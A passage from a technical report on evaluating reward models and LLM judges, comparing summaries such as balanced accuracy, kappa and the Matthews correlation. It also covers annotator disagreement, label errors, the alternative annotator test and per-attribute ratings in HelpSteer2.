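It is 0.244 in the example. With π as the share of positive labels and q as the share of outputs that the model passes, the same formula becomes

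MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The MCC therefore depends on the class accuracies, the class balance and the model's pass rate. For a model that does better than chance, it is also the geometric mean of J and a counterpart of J based on the model's verdicts, which is precision plus the share of rejections that are right, minus one. In the example, that counterpart is 0.941 + 0.339 − 1 = 0.280, and √(0.213 × 0.280) = 0.244. A model has a high MCC only if it is accurate on both classes and its passes and rejections are both usually right. Like the other summaries, the MCC doesn't show which of these is weak.

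| Summary | Example model | Passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 94.1% | 92.5% |
| F1, good outputs as positive | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| F1, bad outputs as positive | 29.0% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 62.0% | 48.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.213 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of class accuracies | 40.1% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.241 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.244 | undefined (0/0), by convention 0 |

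### The area under the ROC curve

All of these summaries are computed from verdicts, so they describe a model at one threshold. The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is computed from the scores. The curve plots accuracy on positives against the false pass rate for every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the classes perfectly, and 0.5 is chance level.

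This is stricter than pairwise accuracy on preference data, because it also compares outputs for different prompts. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, pairwise accuracy was 100%, but the area is only 0.75. The good output for prompt B (score 1) ranks below the bad one for prompt A (score 2), so one of the four comparisons between a good and a bad output is wrong.

The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on which threshold is used, so a model can have an area of 1 and still pass every bad output if its developers set the threshold too low. The area also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, such as those at which the model rejects most good outputs. It can't be calculated from the 1,000-output example, which gives only one point on the curve, with a false pass rate of 74.7% and an accuracy on positives of 96.0%. J is the height of that point above the diagonal that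 represents chance.

### How kappa changes with the class balance

A model that is 90% accurate on each class has an overall accuracy of 90% on any mix of outputs. Several of the summaries nevertheless change with the mix:

| Summary | 50% positive labels | 95% positive labels | 5% positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
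| Precision | 90.0% | 99.4% | 32.1% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 94.5% | 47.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 90.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.43 because chance agreement rises. When half the labels are positive, passes assigned at random at the model's pass rate would disagree with the labels on 50% of the outputs. The model disagrees on 10%, one fifth of that. When 95% of the labels are positive, random passes would disagree on only 17.6%, and the model's 10% is more than half of that. Equally accurate models may therefore have a kappa of 0.43 on one test set and 0.80 on another.

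Medical statisticians have long known this effect. Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990 in a pair of papers entitled "High agreement but low kappa". *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) summarizes and illustrates their work. In one table, two raters agree on 85 of 100 cases, each says yes about half the time, and kappa is 0.70. In another, the raters also agree on 85 cases but say yes to 85 and 90 of them, and kappa is only 0.32. Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a less familiar paradox, in which kappa rises when the raters differ more in how often they say yes. Two raters who agree on 60 of 100 cases have a kappa of 0.13 if they say yes to 60 and 70 cases, but 0.26 if they say yes to 60 and 30. This can raise kappa for a reward model whose pass rate is far from the annotators' share of positive labels.

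Their remedy was to report two figures, one for each label:

positive agreement = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + errors)

negative agreement = 2 × correct rejections / (2 × correct rejections + errors)

Vanbelle and colleagues point out that positive agreement is the same as the F1 score. Negative agreement is the F1 score for the negative class. The example model has a positive agreement of 95.0% and a negative agreement of 29.0%, which shows that it is weak on the negative class. Unlike the class accuracies, these two figures change with the class balance. The model that is 90% accurate on each class has a negative agreement of 90.0% on an even mix and 47.4% when 95% of the labels are positive.

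de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, defend that dependence. Positive agreement answers a question that a doctor might ask: if I see progression of a disease in these X-rays, how likely is a colleague to see it too? The answer should depend on how common progression is. They object to kappa because it relates the errors to the variation in the sample. Their analogy is a scale that is off by half a kilogram, which is adequate for weighing adults but not newborn babies. The scale's error is the same in both cases, but adults differ far more in weight. Kappa falls in the same way when nearly all cases belong to one class, even if the raters make no more errors than before.

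#### Corrections that bring back the old problem

Statisticians have also proposed replacements for kappa that stay high when agreement is high, but these are less useful than kappa for checking a reward model. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2 × observed agreement − 1, so it adds no information to overall accuracy. It defines chance as the toss of a fair coin. The definition of chance hardly matters in Vanbelle and colleagues' example of obstetricians who classify 20 heart-rate traces, where three versions of kappa give 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. But for the example reward model, the same three versions give 0.81, 0.24 and 0.24.

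Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another alternative, the B-statistic, because it stays close to the observed agreement when most cases fall into one class. It divides the sum of the squared counts of agreement by the sum of the products of the matching row and column totals. It is 0.899 for the example model and 0.925 for the rule that passes everything. Gwet's AC1, which they also discuss, is 0.894 for the model and 0.919 for the rule. All three replacements for kappa are therefore higher for the rule than for the model, so kappa's low value was more useful as a warning.

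#### What kappa is for

Kappa is the same if the model and the annotators swap roles, so it treats neither side's labels as the truth. It therefore suits two annotators of equal standing. Shankar and Bangdiwala call agreement between such raters "reliability" and agreement with a gold standard "validity". Accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives measure validity, and they change if the two sides swap roles.

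Kappa is still useful for checking reward models because human labels of text quality are not strictly a gold standard. On the same outputs, one can compare the kappa between the model and an annotator with the kappa between two annotators. It is unsafe to compare kappas from test sets with different class balances.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* adds that an error can sometimes raise kappa or the MCC. For kappa, this can happen even with two labels. A model that makes 50 false passes, 50 false rejections and no correct judgments has a kappa of −1, and 50 more false passes raise it to −0.8. With two labels, this happens only when a model does worse than chance, so it rarely matters in practice.

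### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should choose LLM judges by balanced accuracy. Their concern is how well a judge can compare systems by the share of outputs that have some property, such as breaking a safety rule. They set three criteria for a good summary:

1. It doesn't change when the class balance of the labelled test set changes.
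2. It doesn't depend on which class is called positive.
3. It reflects how well the judge recognizes both classes.

Overall accuracy fails the first and third criteria, and F1 fails all three. Macro-F1 and kappa fail the first. J and balanced accuracy meet all of them, and Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for reporting because its scale is more familiar. (The harmonic mean of the class accuracies, which they don't discuss, also meets the criteria.)

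They illustrate the choice with two judges that graded a proprietary set of 1,000 outputs, 83 of which broke a rule. Those 83 have negative labels in this report's terms.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 (76%) | 47 (57%) |
| Good outputs passed, of 917 | 784 (85%) | 848 (92%) |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| F1, violations as positive | 45% | 47% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

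A developer who compares the judges by overall accuracy, F1 or macro-F1 will choose judge B, which misses 36 violations while judge A misses 20. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had five systems, whose outputs broke a rule between 1% and 50% of the time, and three judges with randomly drawn class accuracies. The best judge in a scenario was the one whose verdicts put the most pairs of systems in the right order. They also scored each judge on a labelled test set and checked whether the highest-scoring judge was the best one.

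| Summary used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Overall accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The loss from using overall accuracy more than doubled when violations made up 0.5–5% of the test set instead of 30–70%. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labelled outputs, additional labels hardly improved the choice. (The paper's main text gives the test set as 800 outputs and its appendix as 2,000, so it is unclear which size the percentages belong to.)

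The order of the four summaries is plausible, but the percentages depend on how the researchers sampled the judges. They drew both rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than a coin toss. The judges a developer would seriously consider are more alike, so they are harder to tell apart. The comparison also leaves out kappa and the MCC.

### Equal weights imply a cost

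Balanced accuracy gives both classes the same weight, so an error on the rare class counts for more than an error on the common one. With 83 violations and 917 good outputs, one false pass lowers balanced accuracy as much as about 11 false rejections (917/83), so choosing by balanced accuracy means treating a false pass as about 11 times as bad as a false rejection.

Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but wrongly rejects 64 more good outputs. Judge A is the better choice for filtering if a false pass is more than 64/16 = 4 times as bad as a false rejection. That is easily true for dangerous instructions, but probably not for slightly clumsy wording. When it isn't true, judge B, which has the higher overall accuracy, is the better choice.

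The relative weight that balanced accuracy gives the two errors also changes with the test set. A false pass counts 1.5 times as much as a false rejection if 40% of the outputs are bad, and 99 times as much if 1% are. But a bad output seldom does more harm just because bad outputs are rarer. The figure's independence from class balance makes it stable, but is also a reason not to use it to measure harm.

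Collot and colleagues could answer that they want to compare systems, not filter outputs. They rely on J for this because it is the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two systems. But J ignores the random variation in a judge's verdicts, which also affects whether a developer can detect that difference. Their second case shows that this matters. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 were violations. Judge C caught 50 of them and wrongly rejected 20 good outputs, while judge D caught 40 and wrongly rejected none. Balanced accuracy is 61% for C and 60% for D, and they conclude that C is better.

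Suppose these judges each grade 1,000 outputs from a system with 20% violations and 1,000 from a system with 25%. On average, C flags 7.0% of the first system's outputs and 8.1% of the second's, while D flags 4.0% and 5.0%. C's gap is slightly wider but varies more between samples, with a standard deviation of 1.18 points against 0.93 for D. By the normal approximation, C ranks the two systems correctly about 83% of the time and D about 86%. D is therefore the better judge for the comparison that balanced accuracy is meant to serve. The MCC, whose formula includes the variation in the verdicts through q(1 − q), is 0.35 for C and 0.41 for D.

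This means that a small lead in balanced accuracy is weak evidence that one judge is better than another, even though balanced accuracy did best of the four summaries tested in the simulation. On a set with few bad outputs, chance alone can produce such a lead. In the example with 75 bad outputs, changing the verdict on one of them moves balanced accuracy by 0.67 points and overall accuracy by only 0.1.

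Collot and colleagues prefer a single figure because two class accuracies can leave it unclear which judge is better. But when each judge is better on one class, ranking them by a single figure means assuming how much each kind of error matters. Collot and colleagues also advise readers to inspect the two-by-two table and the class-specific error rates.

### Two summaries, two best judges

Balanced accuracy and the MCC disagree in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026). Seven LLM judges decided whether each of 3,241 programs was correct without running it. Seven other models had written the programs for 463 programming problems, and 80.4% of the programs passed the full set of tests. The study compared the judges' decisions with the test results rather than human labels, so it shows how the summary figures behave but not how well the judges agree with people.

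Shu reports each judge's rejection rate, overall accuracy and MCC. Together with the share of correct programs, these determine the class accuracies and balanced accuracy, which the table gives to the nearest percentage point.

| Judge | Rejects | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on faulty programs | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5-Turbo | 10.5% | 87.2% | 98% | 44% | 71% | 0.541 |
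| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.5% | 80.4% | 85% | 60% | 73% | 0.426 |
| Claude Haiku | 20.9% | 79.0% | 86% | 50% | 68% | 0.349 |
| Qwen3-max | 29.2% | 72.8% | 77% | 55% | 66% | 0.280 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 73.7% | 75% | 67% | 71% | 0.359 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 64.2% | 63% | 67% | 65% | 0.247 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 52.6% | 58.5% | 54% | 78% | 66% | 0.253 |

Only GLM-5-Turbo has a higher overall accuracy than the 80.4% that a judge would get by accepting every program. It also has by far the highest MCC, but Kimi-K2.6 has the highest balanced accuracy. GLM-5-Turbo rejects few programs, and about 82% of its rejections are correct, compared with only about half of Kimi-K2.6's. Unlike balanced accuracy, MCC takes into account how often a judge's rejections are correct.

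Shu wanted to know whether stricter judges are worse or only look worse because most of the programs are correct. Across the seven judges, the correlation between rejection rate and overall accuracy is −0.99. It weakens to −0.61 with balanced accuracy, which suggests that much of the link comes from the class balance. The correlation is −0.85 with the MCC, which Shu calls robust to the base rate. Shu takes this as evidence that the stricter judges are in fact worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

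That conclusion is probably too strong. The factor by which the MCC differs from J depends on the judge's pass rate. On these programs it is 1.29 for GLM-5-Turbo, the most lenient judge, and 0.80 for Doubao-Seed-1.6, the strictest. Two judges with the same J would have very different MCCs at those pass rates, which explains part of the −0.85. Seven judges are also too few to estimate such correlations precisely.

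The class accuracies are more useful for choosing between the two leading judges. On 1,000 programs with the same mix of correct and faulty programs, Kimi-K2.6 would catch about 31 more faulty programs than GLM-5-Turbo and wrongly reject about 99 more correct ones. Kimi-K2.6 is the better choice if accepting a faulty program is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

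## How disagreement among annotators limits the comparison

Tests can show whether a program is correct, but helpfulness, clarity and tone can only be checked against annotators' judgments, and annotators often disagree. When a reward model disagrees with the human label, the model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both judgments may be reasonable.

### What the human label is when annotators differ

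Suppose three of five annotators label an output positive and two label it negative. If researchers use the verdict of one annotator chosen at random, the label has a 60% chance of being positive. If they take a majority vote, the label is positive. If an experienced reviewer decides, it could be either. Researchers can also use the 60% share of positive votes as the label and compare it with a probability from the model.

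The majority vote of several labelers is usually more reliable than one labeler's choice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose the better of two summaries. Single labelers matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers matched it 77% of the time. If the labelers had erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, the majority would have matched it about 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The errors were therefore probably concentrated on certain pairs, where extra votes help less.

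*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge AI agents operating a computer, uses adjudicated labels. Three annotators judged each recording independently and wrote down their reasons, and experienced researchers settled the disagreements. The labeling, review and a recheck of the hardest cases took about 800 hours.

Some researchers also discard disagreement before they compute the label. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set for training reward models, three to five annotators rated each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged the three ratings closest to each other, but dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 and attribute it partly to this filtering, so two new annotators would probably agree less.

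A single label also hides how close the vote was. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two pairs of summaries that 22 people judged, one with a vote of 22 to 0 and the other with a vote of 11 to 11. Any single label for the second pair is arbitrary, but an accuracy figure penalizes a model as much for disagreeing with that label as for disagreeing with the unanimous one.

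### Annotator agreement is a benchmark, not a ceiling

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports how often labelers agreed with each other for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with RLHF. The labelers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels the researchers did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time.

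To test whether reward models generalize to other people, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups. They trained on four groups, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of unseen labelers with 69.6%. Testing only on labelers from the training groups would have overstated accuracy on new people by about three points.

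The 72.6% agreement between annotators is not an upper limit on the reward models' accuracy, which is 72.4%. If a share m of annotators would give an output its more common label, two random annotators agree on the output with probability m² + (1 − m)², while a model that always gives the more common label matches a random annotator with probability m. The model's probability is higher by (1 − m)(2m − 1). Since m is at least one half, this difference is positive unless the annotators are unanimous or evenly split, in which case it is zero.

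The best possible model matches single annotators at least as often as they match each other. If annotators agree on a share A of two-way choices, the limit on a model's accuracy against single annotators is between A and ½(1 + √(2A − 1)). For InstructGPT's labelers, this range is 72.6% to 83.6%. The limit is 72.6% if about 45% of the choices are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, and 83.6% if every choice has the same 84% majority. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where in this range the limit falls.

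In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each pair of research reports. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a "practical upper bound" for models trained on these labels. The researchers' system, a language model trained to write grading criteria, reached 65.7%, and they conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of the remaining errors. That doesn't follow, because at that level of agreement a model could match a new expert up to 83% of the time, and the majority of three experts up to 92%.

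Agreement between annotators is still a useful benchmark for a model if both are measured the same way. *ForeSci* (2026) tests a trained model that predicts how persuasive people find answers about AI research. Pairs of annotators correlated at 0.818 on average, and the model correlated at 0.726 with the mean of three annotators' ratings. That mean is less noisy than a single rating, so a fourth, equally reliable annotator would correlate with it at about 0.87. The gap between the model and a human annotator is therefore larger than the difference between the two published figures.

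Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of nine video reward models, uses pairs of videos that differ in a known way, such as one reusing frames. People picked the expected video in 84% to 100% of pairs, depending on the type of difference, and did better than the best reward model on every type. But when people compared videos from three similar generators, they agreed only 59.4% of the time.

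A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how often annotators agreed with each other on the same pairs. In *DualEval* (2026), after the researchers removed ties, a proprietary reward model picked the response people preferred in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 74.2% of general ones. The model may be worse at judging answers to general questions, or people may agree less about them.

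### Label errors do the most damage to the rare class

Even a small share of wrong labels can badly distort accuracy on negatives. Suppose that 75 of 1,000 outputs are truly bad and that annotators mislabel 3% of each class. On average, they label 72.75 bad outputs and 27.75 good ones as negative, so about 28% of the negative labels are wrong (27.75 / 100.5).

A perfect reward model, tested against these labels, would seem to make mistakes:

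| Annotators' error rate in each class | Perfect model, overall accuracy | Perfect model, accuracy on positives | Perfect model, accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| 3% | 97.0% | 99.7% | 72.4% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 99.6% | 60.6% |

Measured accuracy on the positive class barely changes, because only about two of the roughly 900 outputs labeled positive are bad. Measured accuracy on the negative class falls further as bad outputs become rarer. If only 1% of the outputs are bad and annotators mislabel 3% of each class, a perfect model scores about 25% accuracy on the outputs labeled negative.

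Majority voting helps a lot if annotators err independently. Three annotators who each have a 3% error rate produce a wrong majority only 0.26% of the time, and a perfect model would then score about 97% on negatives. Voting helps much less if an output leads all three annotators to make the same mistake.

Real error rates can be higher than 3%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabeled the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so that rate doesn't apply to yes/no labels on text, but it shows how many errors can remain in a heavily used test set.

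#### Rechecking the labels

Low accuracy on negatives can therefore come from the model or from the labels. Reviewers can find out which by judging the apparent false passes again. If they confirm the negative labels, the model is weak, but if they overturn most of them, the low accuracy came from the labels.

The example reward model rejected 19 of the 75 outputs that annotators labeled negative. Suppose annotators mislabel 3% of good outputs and 3% of bad ones, independently of the model's errors. Then about 29 of the 75 are really good, and careful reviewers would find that about 27 of the 56 the model passed were labeled wrongly. The model's true accuracy on negatives would be about 38%, compared with the measured 25.3%, so label errors of this size wouldn't explain most of its weakness.

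Rechecking only the labels where the model and the annotators disagree favors the model, because a changed label can only turn an error into a match. Reviewers who chose labels by coin toss would still remove about half of the example model's 93 errors, raising its overall accuracy from 90.7% to about 95.4% and its accuracy on negatives from 25.3% to about 57%.

Rechecking only the disagreements can overstate a reward model's accuracy, even when reviewers are careful, because they never see the outputs on which the model and the annotators made the same mistake. Suppose that annotators overlook 15 of 75 bad outputs, and that the model passes those 15 and 30 others. It catches 30 of 75, or 40%. After a perfect recheck of all disagreements, the 15 are still labeled good, so the model appears to catch 30 of 60, or 50%. Shared mistakes are likely when the model has learned from the same annotators.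 Reviewers therefore also need to recheck a random sample of the agreements, without knowing the earlier verdicts.

A model's suggestions can also influence reviewers, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge about their own procedure. They describe an earlier case study of difficult images where GPT-4o, a general model, had contradicted trained annotators. The annotators accepted or added its label in about half the cases. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but the annotators knew the model's label, which may have influenced them.

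When a general model reviews the labels, a reward model's accuracy measures agreement with that model rather than with people. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge each pair in a well-known preference data set four times, and dropped pairs on which its verdicts split evenly. The best trained reward model reached 74% to 80% accuracy on the cleaned test sets, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the correct answers.

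### The alternative annotator test

Instead of asking how often a model matches the human label, one can ask whether it does so as well as another annotator would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a test of this for LLM judges. Nothing in it depends on how the judge produces its verdicts, so it would also work for a trained reward model with a threshold. For yes/no labels it goes as follows:

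1. Set one annotator aside. For each output, compute the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the annotator set aside.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance, ε.
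4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose annotators A, B and C label an output negative, positive and positive, and the judge labels it positive. If we set A aside, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and A agrees with neither, so the judge scores higher. If we set B aside, the judge and B each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict never scores lower than the annotator set aside.

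The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass even though the expert does better noticeably more often, so passing shows only that the judge is good enough given the savings.

The researchers tried six general models on ten data sets. On nine of the data sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

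#### A judge that never rejects anything can pass

The basic test has the same weakness as overall accuracy. Suppose 7.5% of outputs are bad and three annotators each independently mislabel 3% of outputs. A rule that labels every output good ties with the excluded annotator on about 90% of outputs and trails that annotator by about 4 points overall. With 300 outputs, the rule would usually pass the test even at an allowance of 0.1.

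Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report signs of it in their data. Annotators gave 89% of the summaries in one set the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test on this attribute, even though its scores over all attributes correlated only weakly with the annotators'. Their remedy is to weight the outputs so that each label counts equally, much as balanced accuracy does. The pass-everything rule would then trail by about 33 points and fail.

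In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a successor that doesn't require the same annotators to label every output. It repeatedly draws three human labels per output, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. A judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, so a judge doesn't benefit from always giving the same answer. In the example above, the pass-everything rule would lower alpha from about 0.68 to 0.31.

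In their experiments, 18 general models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set, or in 95 with the best prompt for each. One data set, of photographs, also had reference labels. On that data set, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test measures what it should, but it comes from only one task, with very high human agreement. A judge that answers at random can pass if annotators hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2.

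### When more than one verdict is defensible

Both tests assume that annotators are trying to find the same answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study LLM judges on tasks where several ratings of one output may be reasonable. They trace differences between ratings to three sources:

- Raters interpret the output or the instructions differently.
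- Raters make mistakes, for instance because their attention lapses.
- Raters who find several answers reasonable have to choose one, and they don't all choose alike.

The third source can produce a misleading majority. Suppose 30% of raters think only "positive" is a reasonable label for an output, and 70% think "positive" and "negative" are both reasonable. If 80% of the second group choose "negative" when forced to pick, the output gets 56% negative votes. The majority label is then "negative", although every rater considers "positive" reasonable, and the comparison marks a judge wrong for choosing "positive".

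Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. With yes/no labels, a "maybe" option serves the same purpose if raters use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Researchers can then compare the judge with the whole distribution of answers. They still need a threshold to turn the distribution into a decision, such as suppressing a comment if at least half of the raters find "toxic" a reasonable label. Guerdan and colleagues consider this threshold a policy choice that more annotation can't settle.

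They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by their method. That loss is large, but it was measured only on toxicity, about which people notoriously differ. The method also assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate, and most existing data sets contain only forced choices.

#### Noise or information?

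Omar and colleagues mainly treat disagreement as noise around a shared signal, because training or evaluating a model usually requires one label per output. The 2020 summarization project provides good evidence for this view. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers on the project initially agreed 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the comparison, and about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Many of the original differences were probably oversights, then, although discussion can also lead people to give in.

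Disagreement is most worth treating as information when people are affected differently. Calderon and colleagues point out that in hate speech detection, the one annotator who objects often belongs to an underrepresented group and may notice something the others miss. A majority vote discards that objection, and the alternative annotator test doesn't protect it unless researchers give such votes more weight. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. For such cases, they suggest testing the judge separately within each group.

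Training results support both views. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each. The model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement was clearly the worst, as expected if those labels were mostly noise. But the most accurate model was trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels, not on those with the most agreement. They attribute this to people agreeing most when one summary is obviously better, since a model learns little from such pairs.

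The balance also depends on the subject. The experts who compared research reports agreed more on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). A closer look will usually show who is right when annotators disagree about whether an answer cites the right statute, but it usually won't when they disagree about whether a poem is moving. In the second case, counting the reward model as wrong whenever it sides with the minority treats a difference in taste as an error.

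## Agreement on several quality attributes

An annotator who gives an answer a single overall rating has to weigh accuracy against clarity, length and other qualities. Two annotators may notice the same faults and still disagree because they weigh them differently. Many developers therefore ask annotators to rate each attribute separately and train the reward model to predict all of the ratings.

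Separate scores for each attribute can also show what a reward model rewards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high score that comes 40% from an answer's helpfulness and 60% from its length. With separate scores, a developer could see this and stop counting length.

### From ratings to one score per attribute

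*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues, describes a public data set of such ratings that NVIDIA released in 2024. The data set contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For complexity and verbosity, a higher rating isn't necessarily better, since some prompts call for a long answer and others for a short one. So a developer who wants pass-or-fail verdicts on length first has to decide which ratings count as acceptable.

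The reward model that NVIDIA trained on these ratings is a language model with one extra layer. The language model reads the prompt and the answer and represents them as a long list of numbers, h₁ to h_d. The extra layer computes the score for each attribute k as a weighted sum of these numbers:

score for attribute k = w_k1 × h₁ + w_k2 × h₂ + … + w_kd × h_d

Training minimizes the squared differences between the scores and the annotators' ratings. The model computes all five scores from the same list of numbers, and only the weights differ. If two attributes receive nearly the same ratings in the training data, the model will tend to learn similar weights for them.

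To rank answers, developers have to combine the scores again. In their larger model, Wang and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3, correctness 0.74, coherence 0.46, complexity 0.47 and verbosity −0.33. They searched for the weights that did best on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and then reported an accuracy of 92.0% on the same benchmark. That makes the figure too favorable, but only slightly, because the helpfulness score alone did about one point worse. The result also concerns only the weighted sum, so it doesn't show whether an individual score, such as coherence, agrees with annotators' ratings of that attribute.

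### Annotator agreement differs by attribute

Wang and colleagues measured annotator agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, final data | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
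| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

The final kappa for coherence is only about half that for helpfulness, which seems to mean that annotators can't agree on what is coherent. But coherence ratings also vary much less, and this alone lowers kappa, just as a lopsided class balance does for yes/no labels. If two annotators' ratings have the same mean and the same standard deviation (SD), unrelated ratings differ by 2 × SD² on average when we square the gaps. The weighted kappa is then

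weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap between the annotators) / (2 × SD²)

If the mean squared gap is 0.5 for both attributes, kappa is 0.85 with the standard deviation of the helpfulness ratings and 0.41 with that of the coherence ratings.

We can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the typical gap between annotators (the square root of the mean squared gap). It is about 0.8 points for helpfulness and 0.7 for coherence, or about 0.9 for both if the published standard deviations describe averages of three ratings instead of single ratings. Either way, annotators were roughly as close on coherence as on helpfulness, and kappa is lower for coherence because its ratings are less spread out.

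Even so, the low kappa means that the ratings are poor at separating the more coherent answers in this set from the less coherent ones, so a reward model can learn less from them. The narrow spread also doesn't explain all of the early disagreement. Annotators had been unsure, for instance, whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging an answer's coherence. Kappa rose from 0.169 to 0.387 after the team clarified such points and tightened its checks.

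Filtering makes the attributes harder to compare. The team collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Finally, it dropped about 10% of the answers because their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness but by only 0.011 for complexity. The team and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations overall, so the final column probably overstates agreement, as the figure for HelpSteer3-Preference does.

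A reward model needs a separate human benchmark for each attribute, because annotators agree with each other much more on helpfulness than on coherence. If the model's scores reach a weighted kappa of 0.45 with a single annotator on both attributes, it does about as well as a second annotator on coherence but much worse on helpfulness.

### What an average over attributes hides

Suppose a reward model gives 1,000 answers a pass or a fail on each of four attributes, and annotators do the same:

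| Attribute | Positive labels | Negative labels | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 600 | 400 | 90% | 85% | 88.0% |
| Correctness | 700 | 300 | 90% | 80% | 87.0% |
| Conciseness | 500 | 500 | 86% | 84% | 85.0% |
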